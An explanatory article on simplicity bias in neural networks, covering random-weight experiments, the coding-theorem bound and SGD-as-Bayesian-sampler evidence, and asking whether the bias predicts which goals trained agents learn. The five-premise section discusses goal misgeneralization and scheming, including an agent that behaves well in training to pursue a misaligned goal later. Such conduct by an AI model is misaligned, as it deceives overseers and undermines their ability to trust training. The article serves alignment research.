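# Simplicity bias in neural networks as a prior over learned objectives

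## Why training data leave a network's goal open

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network, at initialisation or after training, to express functions of low complexity under a stated measure. Most researchers who study it want to explain why very large networks do well on examples they were not trained on. Some AI safety researchers also use it to infer which goals a trained agent will have. An agent's goal matters for safety because, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out, an agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal can use those skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent only has accidents.

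### Functions, policies and objectives

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Once the weights are fixed, the network computes one function, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input, including inputs it will never receive. Many different weight settings give the same function. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls the function a classifier when its outputs are labels.

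Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the desired ones. Gradient descent calculates which small change to all the weights would lower the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats this many thousands of times. The loss depends only on the training examples, so two functions that agree on those examples get the same loss however much they differ elsewhere.

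Reinforcement learning replaces labelled examples with trial and error. An agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's policy is the function that maps what it has observed to what it does, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the aim as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Since a policy is also a function, one framework can cover both supervised and reinforcement learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the same definitions for image classifiers and game-playing agents, treating an agent's observation history as the input and its actions as the outputs.

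A learned objective, or learned goal, is what a trained agent pursues, but researchers use the term in two senses. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is mainly concerned with a network that searches internally through possible plans and scores them against an objective it represents. The paper distinguishes this objective from the one an observer would ascribe to the system from its behaviour alone. Shah and colleagues use the ascribed sense, in which an agent has a goal if its behaviour in some setting amounts to performing that task well, whether or not the network represents the goal. Goals of this kind are easy to ascribe, and Hubinger and colleagues remark that even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap. An ascribed goal is informative only if it predicts behaviour in situations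 other than the ones the observer inferred it from.

### A robot and two doors

Suppose a robot enters a room with a green door and a red door, one on the left and one on the right. Its designers want it to leave by the green door and reward it for doing so. In every training room, the green door happens to be on the left. After training, the robot goes left every time.

The designers wanted training to produce the intended goal, "leave by the green door". "Leave by the left door" is a proxy goal, which earns the same reward in training but leads to different behavior elsewhere. The training data are consistent with both goals.

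| Left door, right door | In training? | Action for the green-door goal | Action for the left-door goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, red | yes | left | left |
| red, green | no | right | left |
| green, green | no | either | left |
| red, red | no | either (neither succeeds) | left |

With four kinds of room and two actions, there are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic policies. Training determines the robot's action in one kind of room, which leaves eight policies. In the room with the colours swapped, four of those eight go to the green door and four go left. If all eight are equally likely, the robot has a 50% chance of making either choice there, and more training in the same kind of room would not change that.

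The same count works at any size. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same nineteen numbers, where f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11 are known. That leaves 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion, divided evenly among the nineteen possible values of f(0), with 19¹⁵ for each. Both f(x) = x, which most people would guess, and f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) modulo 19 fit the three points, but the first gives f(0) = 0 and the second gives f(0) = 9.

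Adding rooms with the colours swapped helps only if there are enough of them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider a mouse in a maze whose cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so that "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese". They call a maze distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal. Suppose total reward ranges from 0 to 1 and 1% of training mazes are distinguishing. A mouse that always heads for the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average, so a training method that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may produce that mouse. This shows that training can produce the wrong goal, but the paper does not try to model how likely that is.

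Sometimes the training record also contains information that distinguishes between goals, but training does not use it. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, a button turns on a lamp after ten seconds, nothing else turns it on, and reward depends on the lamp. A careful observer could infer from the ten-second delay before the reward that the lamp is what counts. But training selects on the agent's actions, and an agent that maximises button presses acts identically to one that maximises lamplight. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the textbook example from real software, in which a game-playing agent learned to go to the place where a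 coin had always been.

### What decides between the goals

Many functions fit the training data, so something other than the data determines which one a network learns. Machine-learning researchers call this the inductive bias. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), following Mitchell, defines it as any basis for choosing one generalisation over another apart from consistency with the training examples. The bias can be a restriction, when the network cannot express some functions, or a preference among functions it can express. In a neural network it comes from the architecture, the distribution of the starting weights and gradient descent. Chance also affects which function the network learns. Shah and colleagues note that two runs from different random starting weights may end in different functions.

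The bias need not favour the same features in every experiment. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2022), describes networks trained on blue shapes of one form and red shapes of another. He says that when the colours are swapped, the networks always go by colour. Langosco and colleagues similarly found that a maze agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of the cases they counted. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach coloured shapes, then offered them pairs of objects, and found that shape tended to matter more than colour. Although the training objective did not constrain these choices, a single score for each object could be used to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out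 pairs. So the training data do not settle which feature a network will follow, and the result is not obvious in advance, but it is not random either.

Probability theory offers a way to write such a bias down. A prior is a probability assigned to each hypothesis before seeing the data, and a posterior is the probability after seeing them. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(hypothesis | data) = P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(data).

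Suppose there are two hypotheses about the rewarded door, that it is the green one and that it is the left one, with priors of 0.2 and 0.8. Each hypothesis assigns probability 0.99 to the door it names and 0.01 to the other, to allow for errors in the record. After a thousand rooms with the green door on the left, the record is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the posteriors are still 0.2 and 0.8. In one more room, the green door is on the right and earns the reward. The weights become 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198 for green and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for left, which raises the posterior for green to 0.198 / 0.206, or about 96%.

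The usual candidate for a neural network's prior is P(f), the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. Gradient descent does not apply Bayes' rule, so experiments are needed to test whether a trained network behaves like a draw from the corresponding posterior.

### What "simple" means, roughly

Compare two strings of 32 digits:

01010101010101010101010101010101

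11001000011101011011000111101001

The short instruction "write 01 sixteen times" produces the first string. The second has no evident pattern, and the obvious way to produce it is to write it out in full. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. At 32 digits the two strings differ only slightly in complexity, but at a million digits the patterned string still has a tiny program, while a typical random string needs one about a million bits long. Simple strings are rare because there are few short programs. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself.

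Listing a function's outputs in a fixed order turns it into a string. In the table's order, the policy of the robot that always goes left is LLLL, and one of the policies that serve the green-door goal is LRLL. If the input were a camera image, the list would be astronomically long, and the gap between a policy with a short rule and one without would be enormous.

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and no program can compute K(x) for every string, so experimenters use proxies. Ebtekar and colleagues also observe that any prior looks like a simplicity bias if one can choose a description language that gives the likeliest hypotheses the shortest codes. With the priors above, "left" would get a code of one bit and "green" a code of three, making "left" simpler by construction. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a related objection to explanations of why networks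 generalise. No theorem ties the simplicity of an individual function to good performance on new data, and the familiar word "simplicity" obscures this. A claim that training favours simple goals therefore has content only if the measure of simplicity is fixed beforehand.

### The inference in five premises

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies whose features are simpler than those of the intended goal, or otherwise more favoured by the network's inductive biases. They cite work on random networks as support. Drawing conclusions about agents' goals from that work requires five premises.

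1. **Random networks favour simple functions.** Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis made the case in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), and Mingard and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), report that P(f) falls exponentially as the complexity of f rises.

2. **Training keeps that preference.** Here the condition is explicit. According to *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), P(f) should inform the bias of trained networks as long as gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference with P(f) as the prior.

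3. **It holds for agents' policies as well as for classifiers.** A policy is a function, so the first premise carries over on paper. But an agent's own actions determine which training data it gets, which is not true of a classifier. *Patterning* (2026) reports a theoretical extension to reinforcement learning in which the posterior can favour a simpler policy over a more complex one that earns more reward.

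4. **A preference for simple policies is a preference for simple goals.** This step is easy to take without noticing. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* asks whether training selects simple goals, argues from the number of weights needed to encode a policy, and concedes in a footnote that goals and policies differ. They differ even for the robot, where four policies serve the green-door goal and only one serves the left-door goal in every room. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) calls it natural to put a simplicity prior on proxy goals, then warns that the choice of reference machine, the computer relative to which one measures program length, can make the probability of any given goal arbitrarily large or small.

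5. **The simplest goals that fit training are not the intended ones.** Hubinger and colleagues argue by counting: many more misaligned objectives than aligned ones fit the training record, so some misaligned objective will probably be simpler than any aligned one. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) goes further and argues that a bias of this sort can lead to misalignment even where the data single out the aligned behaviour as the optimum. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a special case in *Scheming AIs* (2023), where the misaligned goal leads the agent to behave well in training as a means to pursuing that goal later.

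The inference needs all five premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, supposing the ones before it true, should give the whole chain about 33%. But if a premise is false, it does not follow that agents learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy may also bring reward more often during training and so be easier to learn, a reason to expect proxies that needs no premise about simplicity. The first four premises are neutral about safety, and the fifth makes the conclusion worrying. In a training set-up where the intended goal was the simplest one that fitted, the same simplicity bias would favour it.

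## How often random weights produce simple functions

The first of the five premises is the easiest to test because the test involves no training. Researchers draw weights at random, record the function the network computes, and repeat.

### Defining P(f)

A network needs starting weights before training can begin, and programmers usually draw them from a bell curve centred on zero. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, write P(f), the probability that such a draw gives the function f, as an integral over all weight settings Θ:

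P(f) = ∫ 1[N(Θ) = f] P_par(Θ) dΘ

Here N(Θ) is the function the network computes with weights Θ, P_par is the distribution the weights are drawn from, and 1[…] is 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore the share of weight space that produces f, with more likely starting weights counting for more.

One can work this out by hand for a small enough network. A perceptron, the simplest neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. In this example it has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and its weights w₁ and w₂ are drawn independently from the same bell curve. The four possible inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11, so a function is a string of four outputs, and there are 2⁴ = 16 such strings.

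| Weights | Outputs on 00, 01, 10, 11 | P(f) |
|---|---|---|
| both negative | 0000 | 1/4 |
| both positive | 0111 | 1/4 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₁ larger in size | 0011 | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₂ larger in size | 0010 | 1/8 |
| w₁ negative, w₂ positive, w₂ larger in size | 0101 | 1/8 |
| w₁ negative, w₂ positive, w₁ larger in size | 0100 | 1/8 |

The other ten functions never occur, including 0110, which is 1 when the two inputs differ. If every function were equally likely, each would have a probability of 1/16. So even this network is biased toward some functions before it sees any data.

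Nobody can compute the integral by hand for a network with thousands of weights, so experiments estimate it by drawing random weights many times and counting how often each function appears. Counting only works if functions recur, so most of these experiments use networks with a few binary inputs.

### Seven inputs, 128 outputs

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis describe the best-known experiment in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one binary output. The units were ReLUs, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Seven binary inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 outputs. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the team checked that the network could express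 almost all of them.

They drew weights up to ten billion times and ranked the functions by how often they appeared. The frequencies varied over as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed. If all functions had been equally likely, the chance of seeing even one function twice would have been about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹. The frequencies followed a version of Zipf's law with no free parameters, in which the function of rank r has probability 1/(r ln N), where N = 2¹²⁸ is the number of functions. Since ln N is about 88.7, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1% under this formula, roughly 4 × 10³⁶ times the uniform probability.

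Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimate that P(f) ranges over 39 orders of magnitude, but they get that number by extrapolating the formula to functions that nobody has sampled. Ten billion draws are too few to measure a probability far below one in ten billion, and a function that appears once may be much rarer than its frequency suggests. The directly measured part of the range is still very large. A function that appears a hundred times in ten billion draws has a probability of around 10⁻⁸, about 3 × 10³⁰ times what it would be if all functions were equally likely. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a normal distribution, or changing the variance, had very little effect on the curve.

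To find out whether the common functions were simple, they used Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which comes from a file-compression method. The method reads a string from left to right and cuts it into phrases, starting a new phrase whenever the current one stops being a copy of something earlier. A repetitive string needs few phrases. For a string x of length n, the measure is

K_LZ(x) = log₂(n) × [phrases reading forwards + phrases reading backwards] / 2,

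except that a string of all zeros or all ones gets just log₂(n). With n = 128, log₂(n) is 7, so a constant function has complexity 7. The alternating string 0101… splits into three phrases ("0", "1" and a copy of the pattern for the rest), which gives it complexity 21. A string with no pattern typically needs more than twenty phrases, for a complexity above 140.

Across 10⁸ draws, all the high-probability functions had low LZ complexity, and the highest probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. The same pattern appeared when complexity was measured by the size of a minimised Boolean formula for the function, and by two measures of how readily the output changes when the inputs do. The result does depend on listing the inputs in a sensible order, such as counting upwards in binary, because a scrambled order would make a simple function look complex.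 *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) does not endorse any one measure, and examines whether any bias from the starting weights is still visible after training.

Simplicity bias makes a given simple function more likely than a given complex one, but this does not mean that a random network usually computes a simple function, because there are many more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if the probability of each falls as 2^(−K), the two effects cancel. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found nearly this result when they added up the probabilities at each level of complexity. For ReLU networks and some others, the total was nearly flat, so a random network was about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of another. If functions were chosen uniformly, about half of all draws would have the maximum complexity, and a very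 simple function would in practice never appear.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) points out that if the function behind the training data is simple, one could therefore in principle learn it by drawing random weights until a set fits every example. A function with a probability of 1% would take about a hundred draws on average. A complex function would take too many draws for this to be practical.

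Counting is impossible for large networks, so Valle-Pérez and colleagues looked only at how random four-layer convolutional networks labelled 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They estimated the probability of each labelling with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches the behaviour of infinitely wide networks. Simpler labellings were again more probable. This test is weaker evidence than the Boolean experiment because it used 250 random networks and an approximation to P(f).

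### Where the exponential comes from

There is a theoretical reason to expect this pattern, and it begins with a computer running random programs. Suppose each bit of the program is a coin flip, and that no valid program is the beginning of another. A program of length l then has probability 2^(−l). The shortest program for a string x has length K(x), so the probability P(x) of getting x is at least 2^(−K(x)). Longer programs can also output x, but Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s that they raise the total by at most a constant factor. The result is the coding theorem:

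2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+c),

where c does not depend on x.

The theorem does not apply directly to neural networks, because they cannot run arbitrary programs. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version for any computable map M from a finite set of inputs to outputs. For a neural network, the inputs are the weight settings, rounded to a fixed number of digits, and the outputs are the functions the network computes.

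1. Given M and the number n that fixes the size of the input set, a short program can run M on every input and tabulate how often each output x occurs. The table contains P(x) for every x.
2. From the table, the program can build a code that gives common outputs short codewords. A standard construction uses about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so an output with probability 1/1024 gets a codeword of 11 bits.
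3. M, n and the codeword together determine x. Write K(x | M, n) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x when M and n are already available. Then K(x | M, n) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + c, which rearranges to P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | M, n)+c).
4. If M and n have short descriptions compared with x, having them available saves little, and K(x | M, n) is close to K(x).
5. An estimate K̃(x), such as LZ complexity, takes the place of the uncomputable K(x). Two constants, a and b, absorb the errors this introduces.

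For a network's functions, this gives the simplicity-bias bound:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f)+b)

The constants a and b depend on the map and the complexity measure, but not on f. Some papers write −b instead of +b. Dingle and colleagues estimate a as log₂ of the number of possible outputs divided by the largest complexity among them, and take b = 0 unless a small sample suggests otherwise. If the most complex of the 2¹²⁸ functions has an LZ complexity of 160, then a = 128/160 = 0.8. With b = 0, the upper bound on P(f) is about 1 in 50 for a constant function (complexity 7), about 1 in 114,000 for the alternating string (complexity 21) and about 8 × 10⁻²⁵ for a function of complexity 100.

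The argument requires a nonlinear map that is simple compared with its outputs and has many possible outputs but far more inputs. The outputs also must not be mostly pseudorandom. The digits of π, for example, come from a short program, but a compression method would wrongly score them as complex because it can't detect their pattern. Valle-Pérez and colleagues argue that networks meet all these conditions, though they consider the last one the least understood. As evidence that networks meet it, they report that no function with high LZ complexity had a high probability.

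The derivation also requires the map from weights to functions to be simple. This condition clearly holds when the number of inputs n is large, because the instruction "put these weights into this architecture and run it on every input" hardly gets longer as n grows, while writing out a typical function takes 2ⁿ bits. But at n = 7 a function takes at most 128 bits, or sixteen characters of text, and a program describing the network in any ordinary language would be longer than that. So the derivation does not strictly cover the experiment that shows the pattern most clearly. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, by Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, acknowledges that the proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity and sufficiently complex functions, and that nobody fully understands why the bound works so well on small systems.

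The derivation shows that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must have short descriptions, but it does not show that P(f) varies at all.

A short description also does not guarantee high probability. The lower bound in the coding theorem holds because a universal computer can run the shortest program for x, whatever that program is. A network can't do this, so a function can be simple and still be rare. Mingard, Rees and colleagues give an example with five inputs, the string 1001 repeated eight times. This function follows a very short rule, since it is 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal, yet it did not appear once in 10⁸ draws. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) treats an abundance of simple but improbable outputs as a normal sign of simplicity bias. Their combined probability is limited, however. According to *Generic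 predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020), outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs, and most inputs are complex. Random weights therefore usually produce a function near the bound, even though most possible functions are not near it.

This is a serious limitation for predicting goals, because a short description of a goal or policy does not by itself show that a random network is likely to express it.

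Valle-Pérez and colleagues suggest that P(f) may roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weights every hypothesis by the length of its program. But the approximation can only be so good. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof, after the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most a half. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Since a neural network is computable, it will always miss some patterns that have short programs.

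### Is the bound trivial?

In a footnote to *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith objects that the bound may have almost no content. His worry is that a code that gives the most likely functions the shortest codewords makes them simple by construction, and that this would work for "any distribution over parameters". He calls it "trivial simplicity" when simpler hypotheses are more probable by definition. Ebtekar and colleagues raise the same worry about priors in general.

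The objection is correct about the first three steps of the derivation. They use this kind of code and hold for every computable map, including maps with no bias toward anything a person would call simple.

The argument gains some content at the fourth step, because that step removes the map from the description. Dingle and colleagues show this with two maps that multiply an input by a 32 × 32 matrix. Both maps were strongly biased, with fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounting for more than half of the inputs. The probable outputs were simple when the matrix had a short description, but not when it was random. The trivial inequality holds for both maps, but only the map with the short description has a simplicity bias.

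The experiments give a better answer to Carlsmith. An LZ score depends only on the 128 digits of a function's output, not on how often the function came up, so the common functions were not guaranteed to score low. Carlsmith says in the same footnote that the LZ results seem "more substantive and interesting". Dingle and colleagues also made a prediction that could have failed. For a map from RNA sequences to folded shapes, they estimated the slope a from the number of shapes and the largest complexity, and the resulting line fitted the upper edge of the measured probabilities well. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) lists protein structures, financial models, differential equations and deep neural networks among the systems that have since shown the pattern.

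So the premise rests mainly on measurement, and the theory explains why the measured relationship is exponential. The premise is therefore only as general as the networks and complexity measures researchers have tried.

### Unbalanced outputs and short descriptions

For one kind of network, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that a bias exists. They considered a perceptron with n binary inputs, of the kind in the table above, with weights from any distribution that stays the same when one flips the sign of a weight. Let T be the number of inputs, out of 2ⁿ, for which the network outputs 1. Their theorem is that

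P(T = t) = 2^(−n) for every t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1.

In the two-input table, each value of T from 0 to 3 has probability 1/4. The function 0000 has T = 0, 0010 and 0100 have T = 1, 0011 and 0101 have T = 2, and 0111 has T = 3. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. If w₁ is larger in size than w₂, the sign patterns (−,−), (−,+), (+,−) and (+,+) give T = 0, 1, 2 and 3. In general, each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns gives a different value of T. The sign patterns are equally likely, so the values of T are too.

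This bias is strong because very few functions have an extreme T. With seven inputs, each value of T from 0 to 127 has probability 1/128. Only one function has T = 0, so its probability is 1/128. The perceptron can express seven functions with T = 1, which have an average probability of 1/896 each. It can express far more functions for each T near 64, so their average probability is much lower. Under a uniform choice among all 2¹²⁸ functions, T would equal 64 about 7% of the time and 0 with probability 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

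The paper calls this a bias towards low entropy. The entropy of a function is H = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), where p = T/2ⁿ is the fraction of inputs that give 1. It is 0 when the output is constant and 1 when zeros and ones are equally common. A function with low entropy always has a fairly short description, since one can state the usual output and list the exceptions. The paper uses this to show that the function's shortest formula has fewer than 2n times the smaller of T and 2ⁿ − T logical connectives. More than 10% of random seven-input perceptrons therefore compute a function with a formula of fewer than 90 connectives. Among functions chosen uniformly, the paper estimates the share at about 2^(−38), or one in 270 billion.

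But a function can have a short description without having low entropy. The alternating string 0101… has as many ones as zeros, so its entropy is 1, the maximum, but its LZ complexity is only 21. Similarly, a string of 32 ones followed by 96 zeros has the same entropy (0.81) as a string of 32 ones scattered at random among 96 zeros, but a much shorter description.

The robot with two doors shows why the difference between low entropy and short descriptions matters for goals. In rooms with one green and one red door, "Always go left" gives the same action whichever side the green door is on, so it has zero entropy. "Go to the green door" gives left in one arrangement and right in the other, so it has maximum entropy, even though its rule is just as short. A bias towards low entropy would therefore favour the first policy, but a bias towards short descriptions might not. The entropy theorem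 shows that a perceptron tends to ignore its inputs, which is a narrower claim than that networks prefer simple goals.

Some evidence suggests a separate preference for short descriptions. Among perceptron functions with T = 64, which all have the same entropy, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues found that the seven most probable were 0101… and its six equivalents. Each copies one of the seven inputs. This second bias is less robust. The theorem about T holds for any symmetric weight distribution, but the preference among functions with the same T was weaker for weights drawn from a uniform distribution than for weights drawn from a bell curve.

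### How architecture changes the bias

In practice, some network design choices strongly affect P(f), although the coding-theorem argument suggests that P(f) depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network.

One factor is how many functions the network can express. A perceptron with seven inputs can compute at most 2⁴⁹ functions, even with an adjustable threshold, while a sufficiently wide network with a hidden layer can compute 2¹²⁸. The number of functions is in the numerator of the estimate for a, so if the largest complexity is about the same for both, the wider network's probabilities should fall more steeply with complexity. This agrees with Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, who measured a stronger bias in a network with one hidden layer than in a perceptron. Once a network can express nearly every function, adding units should make little difference.

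Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that in infinitely wide ReLU networks without threshold terms, adding a layer never raises the expected entropy and almost always lowers it. In very deep networks, the two constant functions have nearly all the probability, about half each. Large random thresholds have the same effect, because a large enough threshold outweighs any input. A bias this strong is undesirable because the network starts out giving the same answer to every input. Other researchers have found that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, makes ReLU networks less likely to compute a constant function.

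One exception to the low-entropy bias is a perceptron without a threshold whose inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1. It must give opposite answers to opposite inputs, so its outputs are always exactly balanced. Adding layers or thresholds restores the bias.

The activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies, can weaken or remove the simplicity bias. The size of the starting weights hardly affects the bias in ReLU networks, but it matters a lot in networks that use tanh, a smooth function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. When the weights are large, each layer of a tanh network amplifies small differences between inputs, which physicists call the chaotic regime. Mingard, Rees and colleagues show that in the limit of infinite width, infinite depth and very large weights, the outputs for different inputs become independent coin flips. Every function on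 m inputs then has the same probability, 2^(−m), so no simplicity bias remains.

They also measured what happens before that limit, in tanh networks with ten layers and seven binary inputs. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the networks behaved much like ReLU networks. At a standard deviation of 8, the random networks mostly computed complex functions, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. This is again because there are so many complex functions. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions but reduces the probability of each by a factor of only 1.8, the total probability is more than 500 times higher sixty bits further up. Random networks therefore mostly compute simple functions only if the advantage of each simple function is large enough to offset how few of them there are. The same team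 was unable to make the bias much stronger than it is in ordinary networks.

In *Neural Redshift: Random Networks are not Random Functions*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) studied other architectural choices. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* summarises their main result as a finding that most of weight space gives functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low but need not be. This is more cautious than claiming a universal preference for simplicity, and it fits the tanh results. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, report that Teney's team could adjust the bias by changing the activation function or the scale of layer normalisation, another rescaling technique. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), the team then learned new activation functions for particular tasks and found that different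 tasks benefit from biases of different strengths. An engineer could therefore choose a network with less simplicity bias, and might have good reason to.

Most current language models are transformers. The evidence on transformers with random weights mostly uses sensitivity, the number of single-input changes that would alter the output, instead of program length. With seven binary inputs, a constant function has a sensitivity of 0, a function that copies one input has a sensitivity of 1, and a random function averages 3.5. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, has the maximum of 7. Mingard, Rees and colleagues cite 2022 work by Bhattamishra and colleagues, which found that transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, have much lower sensitivity with random weights than random functions do. Others had found the same for fully connected networks. Sensitivity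 also correlated with other complexity measures in the 2022 tests. But parity has a very short description despite its maximum sensitivity, so a preference for low sensitivity can conflict with a preference for short programs.

These agreements between measures come from small Boolean problems. In 2023, Mingard, Rees and colleagues knew of no comparable check on standard image datasets. Chang and colleagues have since altered CLIP, a large pretrained model that matches images to text, to strengthen its simplicity bias, and found that an existing sensitivity measure barely changed. For one version of CLIP, it stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 across five settings. Their own measure, which compares the model's sensitivity to coarse and fine image detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. They argue that a simple function with large outputs can score as high on raw sensitivity as a complex function.

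## Does training keep the bias?

P(f) describes untrained networks. It is not very informative about trained networks unless, among the functions that fit the data, gradient descent finds each one with probability roughly proportional to P(f).

### The Bayesian-sampler hypothesis

Suppose someone draws weights at random, throws away every draw that gets a training example wrong, and keeps the rest. Call the training data S. The probability that a surviving draw computes f is the Bayesian posterior

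P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits every training example, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. The data eliminate functions but leave the odds among the survivors unchanged.

Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of examples at each step. P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that a network with random starting weights computes f once SGD has fitted the data S. The hypothesis is that P_SGD(f | S) ≈ P_B(f | S).

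The two-input perceptron from the previous section shows that training and the posterior can differ. If the only training example is that input 10 should give 1, three of the perceptron's six functions fit: 0111, with a prior of 1/4, and 0011 and 0010, with 1/8 each. Dividing by their total of 1/2 gives posteriors of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Suppose we instead train the perceptron in tiny steps and stop as soon as the output is right. Only w₁ changes, because the second input is 0. If w₁ starts out positive, training leaves the function unchanged. If it starts out negative, training raises it to just above zero, where it is smaller in size than w₂, and the result is 0111 if w₂ is positive or 0010 if w₂ is negative. Overall, trained perceptrons compute 0111 half the time, 0010 three-eighths of the time and 0011 one-eighth of the time. Training therefore matches the posterior on 0111, but produces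 0010 1.5 times as often as the posterior predicts and 0011 half as often.

So the hypothesis is at best an approximation.

### A million trained networks

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated both probabilities for the same networks. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images from the MNIST dataset. They treated two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to 100 test images, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

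To estimate P_SGD, they trained networks from a million random starts, stopped each one as soon as it made no training errors, and counted how often each set of test labels appeared. To estimate P_B, they took a million samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process, the statistical model that matches infinitely wide networks. They could not draw weights directly, because almost no random draw would fit 10,000 images.

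The average function that fits the training data has a posterior probability of about 10⁻³⁰. For the functions that appeared in the samples, the SGD and Gaussian process estimates of this probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.7% of the probability for the SGD-trained networks and 99.96% for the Gaussian process. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

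The probable functions were also simple by one measure, the critical sample ratio, which is the share of inputs so close to a decision boundary that a small change could give them a different label. The team randomly flipped test labels to create functions with error rates from 0 to 100%, and found that P_B fell steeply as the error rate and the critical sample ratio rose.

They got similar results with convolutional networks on photographs of clothing, and with four other optimisers, including Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts its step size for each weight. The agreement was looser for film reviews and for a small set of ionosphere measurements.

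Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues suggest that gradient descent behaves like random sampling mainly because some functions take up far more weight space than others. If one function takes up 10²⁰ times as much weight space as another, training is much more likely to reach it first. They compare this to evolution, in which natural selection tends to find the RNA shapes that random sequences produce most often.

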